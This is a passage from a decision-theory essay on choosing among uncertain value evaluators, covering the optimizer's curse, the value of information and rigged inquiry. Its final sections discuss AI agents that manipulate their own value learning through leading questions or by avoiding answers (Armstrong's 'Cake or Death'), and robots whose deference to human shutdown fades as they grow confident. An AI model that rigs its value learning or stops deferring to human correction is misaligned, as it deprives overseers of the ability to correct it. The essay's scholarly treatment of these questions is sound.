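Thresholds can distinguish between choices that get the same mark under v₁. Suppose she had instead chosen between two laboratories, one scoring 10 on achievement and 0 on belonging, and the other 9.9 and 6. The first still gets the top mark under v₁, but it is best only if v₁ has a weight of at least 6 / (0.1 + 6), or about 0.98. By choosing it, she would have given up six points of belonging for a tenth of a point of achievement, so even a small doubt about v₁ should have made her reconsider.

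The threshold depends on the scale, like any comparison between evaluators. If we doubled the belonging scores, A would need a weight of 14/17, or about 0.82. The doctor should therefore report the scores as well as the threshold, and say how much she thinks a point on each evaluator is worth.

She could instead report a single average, which with equal weights is 5 for A and 7 for C. But an option that scored 5 on both evaluators would also average 5, so the average wouldn't show that A is excellent on one view of her life and worthless on the other. Someone who disagreed with her weights would need the separate scores to recalculate the average.

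Separate scores don't tell the doctor which post to take, and with fifty evaluators few people could make sense of them. They also make it easy to cheat, because almost any choice scores well on some evaluator. She could take whatever job she liked and then find an evaluator that rated it highly. She can prevent this by listing the evaluators before she looks at the options. She needs a rule such as the average to decide, but the separate scores are more useful for checking her decision.

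### When the scores are wrong

We have assumed that the doctor knows exactly how much she would achieve in each post, but in practice she has to estimate it. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates for each option are right on average. They define an option's true value as what an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real analysis, such as a $50,000 consulting study, only approximates it.

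The disappointment comes from the selection. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and an estimate that is too high is more likely to come first. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, works through, every option has the same true value, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The winner is then overrated by the following amounts, in standard deviations of the error:

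| Number of options | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Suppose three research posts are each really worth 6 to the doctor, and the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The post she picks will seem worth 7.7 on average, or about 9.1 if there are ten posts.

The result doesn't require normal errors or equal values. Compare the option she picks with the one that is truly best:

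1. The picked option's true value is no higher than the best option's, so subtracting the best option's true value from the picked option's estimate can only understate how overrated the picked option is.
2. The picked option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. The difference in step 1 is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's own estimate.
3. The error in the best option's estimate averages zero, so the picked option's overrating averages zero or more.

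The overrating shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the choice then depends less on errors in the estimates. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best 73% of the time and overrates her choice by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) explains that a simulation error led the original paper to understate how much overrating remains, with figures of 0.22 and 0.05.

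An overrated option can still be the right one to pick. If the doctor knows nothing else about the posts and her errors are all of similar size, the post with the highest estimate is still her best choice, but she will expect too much from it and may give up too much to get it. If some estimates are much rougher than others, the post with the highest estimate may not be the best choice, because it may be overrated by more than the rest.

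Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true values of research posts have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The doctor estimates a post at an established laboratory at 8, with an error of about 1, and a post at a new one at 9, with an error of about 2. Bayes' rule moves the first estimate halfway back to the mean, to 6.5, and the second four-fifths of the way back, to 5.8. She should choose the established laboratory, although its original estimate was lower. An agent who picks the highest corrected estimate avoids the curse if her assumptions about the values and the errors are right.

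Ben-Haim asks where these assumptions are supposed to come from. They can come partly from the estimates themselves, whose spread suggests how much the options really differ. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis uses this kind of evidence. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar article from a year later used it.

Ben-Haim's own proposal doesn't use probabilities. The agent sets the lowest value she would accept and works out how far each option could fall short of its estimate and still reach that value. She divides this distance by the size of the option's likely error and picks the option with the largest resulting margin. If the doctor needs at least a 6, the new laboratory has a margin of (9 − 6) / 2 = 1.5 and the established one (8 − 6) / 1 = 2, so she again chooses the established one. But if she needs at least a 7.5, the margins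 are 0.75 and 0.5, and she should choose the new laboratory. The method is useful when she has a definite minimum in mind, but if she doesn't, the choice of minimum can determine which laboratory she picks.

None of these corrections would reveal that v₁ is the wrong standard. With unlimited resources, the doctor could measure achievement perfectly and still give the village practice a 0.

### When a second evaluator helps

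A second evaluator can reveal errors in the first even if both reflect the same values. Suppose a colleague also estimates how much the doctor would achieve in each post, with errors as large as the doctor's but independent of them. If the doctor uses her own estimates to pick a post and then looks up the colleague's estimate for it, that estimate will be right on average because it played no part in the selection.

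If she instead averages the two estimates before picking, her errors will be smaller but the curse will still apply. With three equally good posts, the overrating falls from 0.85 to 0.60. She will also have no independent estimate left to check her choice against.

All of this depends on the two sets of errors being independent. If the doctor and her colleague were both charmed by the same interviewer, they will overrate the same post. The following figures extend Smith and Winkler's three-option example to a second evaluator whose errors are correlated with the first's:

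| Correlation between the evaluators' errors | Second evaluator's overrating of the first's pick | Overrating if she picks by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When the correlation between a colleague's errors and one's own is 1, the colleague confirms every mistake, and consulting a hundred more like that would not help. Agreement between evaluators is therefore weak evidence unless there is reason to think they would go wrong in different ways. A colleague who trained at the same hospital and admires the same people is a worse check than a stranger who knows the field.

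Errors shared across options have the opposite effect. If the doctor overestimates her own talent, she may overrate every research post equally, which doesn't favour any of them. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the agent picks an overrated option. If the errors always match, the chance is only 50%, and on average the chosen option isn't overrated.

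The belonging evaluator, v₂, can't detect errors of this kind. The research post can score low on v₂ even when its v₁ score is perfectly accurate, because v₂ measures something else. The doctor still needs v₂ to find out what v₁ leaves out, but needs a second estimate of achievement to detect errors in v₁.

### Improving an evaluator

Normal errors grow slowly as the agent considers more options, but some flaws are much worse. Suppose that one option in a thousand has a feature that causes the doctor's evaluator to give it an enormous score. She has about a 0.3% chance of coming across such an option if she considers three, but if she considers ten thousand, she will almost certainly find one and pick it. She could consider fewer options, but then she would miss some good ones. It would be better to improve her evaluator so that she can search more widely. But to call one evaluator an improvement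 on another, she seems to need a standard different from both.

One answer is that her standard is an ideal evaluation function, which her everyday evaluator only approximates. She can then object to picking whatever scores highest in a very wide search, because she expects the winner to be an option that her evaluator overrates and that does badly on the ideal function. Given that expectation, her own evaluator gives the plan of choosing this way a low score. She would also be glad to replace her evaluator with one she thought was a closer approximation.

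One objection is that she doesn't know what her ideal function is. She might accept a description of it today, such as whatever she would want after long reflection, and reject it next year. It is also unclear what she was approximating before she had heard of an ideal function. Yet people in this position do improve their judgement. They regret things that once seemed like good ideas, and see other people fall for propaganda or do obviously foolish things. They can look for patterns in these mistakes, try to resolve conflicts between their judgements, study philosophy and talk to people they trust.

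On this second view, the doctor compares foresight with hindsight. Someone may persuade her that she will like coffee, and she may find after one sip that she doesn't. She doesn't need an ideal function to see that her prediction was wrong.

But hindsight also depends on an evaluator, so regret can be mistaken too. The contentment pill would remove the doctor's regrets without improving any of her decisions. She therefore has to decide which of her later verdicts to trust, which seems hard to do without some idea of what they are supposed to get right. The two answers seem compatible. The idea of an ideal function explains what it would mean for her to be mistaken, and regret is one way for her to find her mistakes, even though she doesn't have the ideal function to compare her own with. An Ethical Subjectivist, who doesn't believe in a correct evaluator, may have only hindsight to go on.

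### Letting someone else choose by the same rule

An agent can also apply her decision theory to itself. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, suggests asking whether someone who uses a decision theory would be happy for other people who use it to choose on her behalf. These proxies share her credences, utilities and attitude to risk, so the test concerns how she pursues her goals, not whether the goals are good. The theory is strongly self-recommending if she would be happy with any such proxy, weakly self-undermining if she would object to some of them, and strongly self-undermining if she would object to all of them.

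The test can flag people who choose as Allais described. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) uses a version of his example in which someone prefers £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same person prefers a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million.

Suppose there is an 11% chance that she will be offered a choice between a safe investment, which pays £1 million, and a risky one, which pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. She has to appoint a proxy before she knows whether she will get the offer.

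| | If she gets no offer, she receives £1 million | If she gets no offer, she receives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy who would pick the safe investment | £1 million for certain | 11% chance of £1 million |
| Proxy who would pick the risky investment | 89% chance of £1 million, 10% chance of £5 million | 10% chance of £5 million |
| Proxy she prefers | Safe | Risky |

If she would pick the risky investment herself, she doesn't want a proxy who would do the same in the first column. If she would pick the safe one, she doesn't want a proxy who would do the same in the second column. If she is indifferent between them, adding £1 to each of the risky one's payoffs is enough to make her prefer it, and the first case then applies. This assumes that she cares only about the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes, not about whether the risk comes from the investment or from her not knowing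 what she will be offered.

Pettigrew and colleagues borrow a comparison from David Lewis, who imagined a consumer magazine that rated a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable. Nobody could completely trust its ratings. Pettigrew and colleagues also argue that a self-undermining theory can't be correct, because if everything it implied about rationality were true, it would be irrational to choose as the theory requires.

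Expected utility theory always passes the test. The theories that permit Allais's choices sometimes fail it in the strong sense, as does the rule of ranking options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability functions. A defender of one of these theories can reply that failure depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to face each decision. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that some of the theories fail under some, but not all, natural assumptions about these probabilities.

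A theory can also approve of itself despite doing badly in a particular case. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a very risk-averse agent is offered two £1 bets on a tennis match. One pays £3 if a certain player wins, and the other pays £3 if that player loses. Taking both would guarantee a profit of £1, but the agent turns each down because it is risky on its own. Suppose, however, that she was equally likely to be offered the same bet twice, in which case taking both could lose her £2. Considering both possibilities in advance, she would still want a proxy who turned down every bet.

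Levi's rule permits any option that is best under some admissible combination of probabilities and values. It does better than the strongly self-undermining theories. An agent who uses it can always find an acceptable proxy who maximises expected utility with the same probability function in every decision. But she would often object to proxies who switch between functions or toss a coin.

Pettigrew and colleagues discuss sets of probability functions, but sets of evaluators lead to a similar problem. Suppose the doctor is equally likely to face a choice between A and C or a choice between B and C. Levi's rule permits A in the first case and B in the second, since each is best under some weights. A proxy who would make those choices gives her an average score of 5 on each evaluator, whereas one who would pick C in either case gives her 7 on each. She should reject the first proxy whatever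 weights she thinks are correct, even though Levi's rule permits both of that proxy's choices.

Unlike the top mark from v₁, a pass on this test is not guaranteed, so failing it can reveal a fault in how an agent chooses. Passing shows much less. As Pettigrew and colleagues point out, a theory that permits every act would also recommend itself. And if the doctor maximises expected value by v₁ alone, she will be willing to appoint anyone else who does the same, so the test won't reveal that she has the wrong values.

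### Evaluators that nobody has thought of

The doctor can only consult evaluators she has thought of, and the correct one may not be among them. When someone comes to consider a possibility that had never occurred to her, philosophers call this awareness growth. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering evidence or reflecting further.

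Someone who expects her awareness to grow can add a catch-all to her list of evaluators, just as she can to her list of states. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, use a catch-all to model L. A. Paul's example of deciding whether to become a parent. On their account, a prospective parent doesn't know which experience she will have and can't list all the possibilities. There may be a kind of tiredness, for example, that she has never imagined.

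*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) argues that people can assign a sensible credence to a catch-all. Many philosophers disagree, usually arguing that we assign credences by comparing claims with the evidence, and that we can't do this for a claim if we don't know what it says. The paper gives the example of someone who has never heard of short stories, receives a wrapped book, and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If she knows that the friend who gave it to her loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think it is probably neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories have later turned out to be false can be confident that the true theory is one nobody has formulated.

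This reply seems right, and it also applies to evaluators. If the doctor has changed her mind three times about what makes a life good, each time because of something she had never considered, she has reason to give some credence to a catch-all evaluator. Suppose she is again unsure about achievement and belonging, and gives them credences of 0.54 and 0.36, with 0.1 for the catch-all. The two known evaluators contribute 5.4 to the research post, 3.6 to the village practice and 6.3 to the town.

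The catch-all has a credence but no scores, so she can't complete the sum, but she can work out how much it could matter. To change her choice, it would have to score the research post more than 9 points above the town, or the village more than 27 points above it. If she is confident that its scores would run from 0 to 10 on her existing scale, she can safely take the town unless the catch-all strongly favours the research post. If her credence in the catch-all were 0.3, with the rest divided in the same proportions, an advantage of about 2.3 points for the research post would be enough, and the town would be a much less secure choice.

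To complete the sum, she would need some idea of what the missing evaluator favours. Steele and Stefánsson have a proposal for outcomes she can't describe. She should ask how someone exactly like her, except for being more aware, would value them. If she is unsure, she should take the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

v(x) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(x),

where x is the outcome and each vᵢ⁺ is a value function that she might have after her awareness has grown. This assumes that all the functions share a scale, that she is indifferent to which of them she ends up with, and that the growth in awareness won't change her probabilities for the events she is considering.

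Her evidence can come from other people's experience, as it does for Pettigrew's prospective parent, or from similar decisions in her own past. Simon Grant and John Quiggin have suggested the rule that unexpected things are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think she can be more discriminating. She may have found, for instance, that surprises in changes of career are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad.

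This method works better for unknown experiences than for unknown values. The doctor may have good evidence about how pleasant surprises at work tend to be, but it is harder to see what evidence she could have that an evaluator nobody has thought of would score the research post above the town. Steele and Stefánsson say that if her fundamental values might change too, she should defer only to later selves who are more enlightened. But she would first have to know which selves those are, and the same difficulty arises with an idealised self. If she can't say which post the unknown evaluator would score higher, the best she can do may be to expect the same score from it for every post, which would not affect her ranking.

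Other rules do even worse with a catch-all evaluator. Because it might favour any option, the evaluators could never all agree, so the unanimity rule would never rule an option out. Choosing the option with the best worst case requires a lowest score for each option, and the catch-all would not provide one unless she assumed it.

A catch-all can still affect how firmly she commits. Suppose the town offers her either a permanent contract or a slightly worse one that she can leave after two years. If she expects to learn something important in that time, she has a reason to take the contract she can leave, even though she has no idea what she will learn or where she will want to go as a result.

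## Learning which evaluator is correct

Besides keeping her options open, the doctor could try to find out what is good before she chooses, by reading, asking people or spending a month in each place. How much effort she should put into this depends on how likely the answer is to change her choice and how much she would gain by changing it.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose someone could tell the doctor for certain which of her two evaluators is correct. The answer would be worth as much as keeping the research post and the village practice both open until she knew what she wanted, which was 3 points:

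Σ pᵢ × (the highest vᵢ(a)) − (the highest Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(a)) = 10 − 7 = 3.

An adviser who is sometimes wrong is worth less. Suppose he names the correct evaluator with probability 0.8, whichever it is. Her credence in achievement rises to about 0.86 if he says "achievement" and falls to about 0.27 if he says "belonging". She takes the research post in the first case and the village in the second, for an expected value of 8, so his advice is worth 1 point. If he is right with probability only 0.6, her credence becomes 0.69 or 0.5. She takes the town in both cases, so his advice is worth nothing, even though it changes her credences.

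The same calculation can show her which doubt to investigate first. Suppose again that the research post depends on a grant she has a 0.8 chance of winning, and that without the grant the post is worth only 2 on achievement. News about the grant alone is worth nothing, because she would take the town either way. Learning only which evaluator is correct is worth 2.04. But if she learns that achievement is what matters, she would also want to know about the grant, because without it she should still take the town. Learning both is worth 2.64.

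In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. Whatever evidence e she gets, the best option given e is at least as good, given e, as the option she would have chosen without it. Averaging over everything she might learn,

Σ P(e) × (the highest EU(a | e)) ≥ the highest EU(a).

The theorem has conditions. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the main ones:

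- The evidence costs nothing. (Economists have also described cases in which people lose because others react to their getting it.)
- The agent's choice doesn't affect how probable the states are.
- She will update and choose later as she now thinks she should.
- Her probabilities are precise and obey the standard axioms, including the one for infinitely many possibilities.

If we treat evaluators as states, the theorem also covers free evidence about which one is correct. The second condition then requires that the doctor's choice of post not affect which evaluator is correct. This is plausible if the question is what makes a life good, but less plausible if the question is what she likes, because a job can change her tastes.

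### What could count as evidence

Suppose a retired colleague tells the doctor that belonging is what matters, and she thinks the probability that he would say this is 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it isn't. Her credence in belonging should then rise from 0.4 to about 0.57. If he says it to every young doctor he meets, her credence should stay at 0.4.

The doctor can check a colleague's testimony about grants by looking at whether he has been right about them before, but to check whether he is a good judge of lives, she would already need to know which lives are good. She can reduce this problem by choosing advisers for reasons that don't depend on either evaluator, such as their having lived both kinds of life and having nothing to gain from her decision.

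Experience mostly resolves doubt about outcomes. Someone who spends a month in a village learns how often neighbours visit and how she feels when they do. But people who disagree about value may also disagree about whether those feelings are evidence for any evaluator.

Arguments are the hardest to fit into the theory. Someone might point out to the doctor that her achievement evaluator gives the maximum score to a researcher whose cure nobody ever uses. She may find this absurd and lower her credence in achievement, although she has learned nothing new about the world. An ideal Bayesian would already know every implication of her own views and learn nothing from the argument, so Good's theorem doesn't strictly apply. We could extend the theorem by treating "this argument convinced me" as an observation, but the doctor would then need to estimate how often bad arguments convince her.

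Regret usually comes too late to help with the choice that caused it, and it is easy to overrate as evidence of which evaluator is correct. The doctor may badly miss her family after a year in the laboratory, but she might have missed the laboratory just as much had she spent the year in the village.

### Asking an oracle

Even when an answer is certain and free, an agent has to correctly value the plan of asking for it. Suppose the doctor plans to ask which evaluator is correct and follow the answer. She expects to end up in the research post with probability 0.6 and in the village with probability 0.4. The achievement evaluator gives that prospect 6 and the belonging evaluator gives it 4. Weighting these values by her credences gives 5.2, so asking looks worse than choosing the town.

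Each evaluator should score only what happens if it is correct. It is therefore a mistake to count the achievement evaluator's low score for the village, because she will go there only if that evaluator is wrong. Asking is then worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 10) = 10.

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, studies this problem for someone who is unsure how to choose, rather than what is good. Rita can keep a sticker, which is worth 32 to her, or bet it on a fair coin toss, which wins her a mug worth 96 if the coin lands heads. She gives equal credence to expected utility theory and to a theory that permits risk aversion. The second theory starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability, so the bet is worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24. An oracle offers to tell her which theory is correct.

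| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average | Each theory only where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask, then choose | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Both theories rank asking below betting, so Rita shouldn't ask under any rule that follows them when they agree. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem covers only agents who are certain to go on maximising expected utility, and Rita might learn that she shouldn't. The last column avoids the problem the same way the doctor did.

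Russell proves that an agent who always values a complete answer must follow a form of dominance. If each theory ranks one option at least as high as another on the supposition that the theory is correct, and at least one ranks it higher, she must rank it higher too. This gives a new argument for hedging. Jane, who enjoys foie gras and risotto equally, should want to know whether animal welfare matters before she orders the foie gras. But whichever answer is true, ordering the risotto is as good as asking first, so she should prefer the risotto. Harman and Weatherson can reply that if animal welfare has no value, Jane would gain nothing by asking. Their reply is consistent, but it makes it hard to explain why people who happen to be right should have looked into the question.

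An agent who also values partial answers faces a tighter constraint. She must rank options by a sum of functions, one for each theory, where each function ranks options as its theory would if that theory were correct. Expected value across evaluators has this form if each evaluator scores only the case where it is correct. But the argument doesn't show that the weights in the sum must be credences, and it doesn't supply the common scale.

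Valuing answers about how to choose can also conflict with valuing ordinary evidence. Rico, who is in a similar position to Rita, can take 23 for certain or accept a gamble that depends on two fair coins. If expected utility theory is correct, the gamble also pays 23. If the risk-averse theory is correct, it pays 32 when the first coin lands tails, and when the first coin lands heads it pays 96 or 0, depending on the second. Under the risk-averse theory, the gamble is worth 22 beforehand, so he should take the 23. But after he sees the first coin, the gamble would be worth 24 if it landed heads or 32 if it landed tails, so he would accept it either way. Looking at the coin would therefore lead him to accept a gamble that he now thinks he should refuse, so he should avoid looking even if it is free.

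Russell finds this conflict puzzling and doesn't decide whether to give up the value of ordinary evidence or the value of answers about how to choose. The conflict needn't affect the doctor, because her evaluators are all of vNM type and disagree only about how good the outcomes are. She can therefore value both kinds of information.

### Splitting an option

The doctor may also learn about value by thinking harder about what her options involve. London and Mohseni model this with Jeffrey's framework, in which an act is a proposition that can always be divided into more specific ones. Suppose she values the town post at 7, and it could be either a clinic job with a day a week for research or a hospital job with night shifts. On reflection, she values the clinic at 9 and the hospital at 5. If the two were equally likely given that she took the town post, 7 was the correct average. But she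 can now choose the clinic, so she gains 2 points.

She needn't know in advance that the numbers will be 9 and 5. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give the two versions of option A after reflection, and let q be the probability she will then give to the first version, given A. The theorem requires that:

- A is already one of her best options.
- Its present value equals its expected value after reflection: U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂].
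- She gives some probability to u₁ and u₂ being different.
- Both versions are possible, so q is strictly between 0 and 1.
- Reflection is free.

Given these conditions, the expected value of her best option after reflection is strictly higher than the value of her best option now. This is because the larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them, and is above it whenever they differ, so the expected value of the better version exceeds U₀(A).

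Each condition matters. If the doctor split the village practice, worth 4, into versions worth 5 and 3, she would gain nothing, because the town would still be worth more than either. The second condition rules out expecting reflection to make an option look better or worse overall. Someone who expects such a shift should change her valuation now.

London and Mohseni also define a quantity equal to an act's probability times its utility, and suggest that an agent could use it to estimate the value of reflection. The theorem and its proof use only utility, and this product would give the wrong answer here. Suppose the doctor thinks she will take the town with probability 0.6 and each of the other posts with probability 0.2. The largest product is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 before the split and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 afterwards. Reflection would appear to make her 1.5 points worse off, only because each version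 is less probable than the two together.

The gain also depends on what she would have done without reflecting. In Jeffrey's framework, the town has a value of 7 on the assumption that she is equally likely to end up in either version. If she expected to notice the difference after accepting the post, and could still choose the clinic then, she should already value the town at 9. The model therefore shows the benefit of reflecting before a choice she can't adjust later. To gain from reflecting, she must also be able to choose between the versions. If the hospital's managers decided where she worked, knowing the two values wouldn't raise the town's value above 7.

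London and Mohseni show that when reflection has a cost, an agent should continue as long as the next step's expected gain is at least its cost, provided that the gains keep shrinking towards zero. If successive steps have expected gains of 2, 1 and 0.5 and each costs 0.6, the agent should stop after the second.

When evaluators disagree, reflection can sometimes settle the choice without weighting them. Suppose the doctor is choosing between the research post, which scores 10 on achievement and 0 on belonging, and the village practice, which scores 0 and 10. She then realises that the research post could be in her home town, scoring 11 on both, or abroad, scoring 9 and −11. If the two versions are equally likely, their averages are the original 10 and 0. The home-town version beats the village practice on both evaluators, so she needn't decide how much each one counts. London and Mohseni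 prove that such a discovery has a positive probability if the agent's beliefs leave room for it. The result is modest, but it applies even when the agent has no common scale for the evaluators.

All of this concerns commitments the agent already has. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think they must either share it or fight over it. They then realise, without adopting any new values, that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. The theorem therefore gives someone who holds only the achievement evaluator no reason to take up the belonging evaluator. It also treats the values an agent has after reflection as the ones to go by, which is safe only if her inquiry was honest.

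### Rigged learning

Suppose the doctor's credences are still 0.6 and 0.4, but her options have changed. The best option on the achievement evaluator, v₁, scores 10, and the best on the belonging evaluator, v₂, scores 6. Each option scores 0 on the other evaluator. She can choose at once, or first conduct an inquiry and then follow the evaluator it supports.

| Inquiry | By the evaluator she follows afterwards | By her original credences |
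|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Honest | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Always answers "v₁" | 10 | 6 |
| Answers "v₁" or "v₂" by rolling a die (0.6 and 0.4) | 8.4 | 4.56 |

An honest inquiry has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 6) = 8.4. A rigged inquiry that always returns "v₁" guarantees her a 10 according to v₁, the evaluator she then follows. But it leads her to the same option whichever evaluator is correct, so by her original credences it is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, the same as no inquiry. An agent who judged inquiries by the evaluator she followed afterwards would give up as much as 1.6 points to have the rigged inquiry instead of the honest one.

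A person could rig an inquiry by talking only to researchers who love their work. If she remembered why she chose them, she would discount what they said, just as she should discount the approval that comes with a self-endorsing choice. So rigging works mainly on people who forget how they got their evidence or are too swayed by it to discount it. It also works on an agent for whom the answer determines which evaluator counts as correct, however the answer was produced.

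The usual remedy is to require that no policy the agent could follow would shift its expected credence in any evaluator:

E[P(vᵢ) after the policy] = P(vᵢ) now.

After an honest inquiry, the credence in v₁ will be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is still 0.6. With the inquiry that always returns "v₁", the expected value is 1, so the requirement excludes that inquiry. Ordinary Bayesian credences meet this requirement automatically.

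However, the die passes the same test. Rolling it moves the credence to 1 or 0 with the right probabilities, although the result of the roll is unrelated to which evaluator is correct. By the original credences, rolling the die is worth (0.6 × 0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0.4 × 6) = 4.56, so the agent would do better not to inquire.

### Artificial agents that learn their values

The problem of rigged learning comes from work on artificial intelligence. A good utility function is hard to write directly into a program, so in *Learning What to Value* (2011) Daniel Dewey suggested having agents learn what to value instead. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong points out that such an agent already has some values while it is learning others. These values can give it a reason to manipulate what it learns, for example by asking leading questions or choosing whom to ask.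 Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

His main example, "Cake or Death", is named after a comedy sketch. An agent gives equal credence to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmer which function is right. If it uses its present values to judge what it will do after the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Using present values this way is the mistake that made asking seem worth only 5.2 to the doctor. If the agent scores each later act by the utility function that is correct in that case, asking is worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2.

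That correction isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. If it works out that the programmer would say "cake", asking is worth 1. But as long as it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 0.5 and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong's first remedy is the requirement on expected credences, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. If the agent knows what it would learn, its credences should already reflect that.

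He then shows that this requirement is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which. It will find out before it acts, so it expects to make three of the easy thing, worth 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the hard thing is right, it would make only one, worth 1. It would therefore avoid hearing this, and would be eager to hear that the easy thing is right. In both cases its expected credence in cake stays at 0.5, so the agent still meets the requirement.

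Armstrong's stronger condition applies the same requirement given any fact h:

E[P(vᵢ | h) after the policy] = P(vᵢ | h) now.

If asking would show that deaths are wrong whenever they are easy, the agent must already give no credence to deaths being right, conditional on their being easy, so it can't gain by not asking. The stronger condition also rules out the die, provided that the facts covered by the condition include how the die would land.

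Armstrong doubts that anyone knows how to build an agent that satisfies the condition, and thinks it may be necessary to limit the facts the condition covers. Such an agent would still seek answers that improved its decisions, but would have no other desire to learn. Adding a separate desire to learn would give it some reason to avoid evidence that might unsettle what it had learned. The condition also doesn't ensure that the agent starts with sensible credences or that its programmer gives good answers.

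Armstrong therefore proposes a simpler design with no credences over utility functions. When the agent changes from u to v, its designers add a constant to v so that the agent expects the same utility with or without the change. If it expects 10 by u without the change and 6 by v with it, its new function is v − 6 + 10. It expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. It acts only on u before the change and only on v afterwards. He accepts that the agent would therefore sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain by its present values, and that it may not protect the mechanism that lets others change its values.

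### Why deference fades

An agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her decide. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as a game in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a human who can switch it off. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it doesn't fully know. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reworks the game to include an explicit method for learning those preferences from the human's choices.

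In a simplified example with invented numbers, a program can accept a job on the doctor's behalf. Accepting is worth 10 if she would want the job and −10 if she wouldn't, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Program's credence that she would want the job | Accept it | Defer, if she never errs | Defer, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
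| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Deferring gives the program information, so it is most useful when the program is most uncertain. If the doctor never errs, deferring is never worse than accepting the job, but its advantage shrinks to zero as the program becomes certain. If she sometimes errs, the program should stop deferring once its credence rises above 0.9, because the expected loss from her mistakes then exceeds the expected benefit of her answer. Even if she never errs, asking her may take time. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the program should act alone once its credence exceeds 0.95.

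Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who errs, or to any human if communication itself lowers utility. The result about human error holds whether the robot is right or wrong. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. When the robot kept only its best estimate of the human's utility function, it never deferred. They conclude that designers should use methods that represent uncertainty. Such methods would prevent unjustified confidence, but they wouldn't preserve deference in a robot that had good evidence for its confidence.

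Benavoli and colleagues also argue that the robot should allow for incomplete preferences. People who have to choose between options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat this as error, which weakens its reason to defer to them. If people can say that they can't compare the options, the robot can represent their preferences with several utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over the robot's other tasks. This gives up von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity condition, but it gives the robot a reason to obey that doesn't depend on its being unsure.

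Like Boutilier's program, the robot is unsure only about what the human wants. If the doctor is herself unsure what makes a life good, the program can learn at most her credences and preferences from her answers, and it could know these perfectly and still not know which evaluator is correct.

### Delegating to an agent with other values

A person who delegates a decision may also be unsure what the other agent values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for delegation to AI systems. The person has a settled utility function but doesn't know the agent's beliefs or utilities.

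They find that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if the two agree almost perfectly. Whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must have the same preference. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough. The agent's superior knowledge can't make up for different values, because some decision will depend on the difference.

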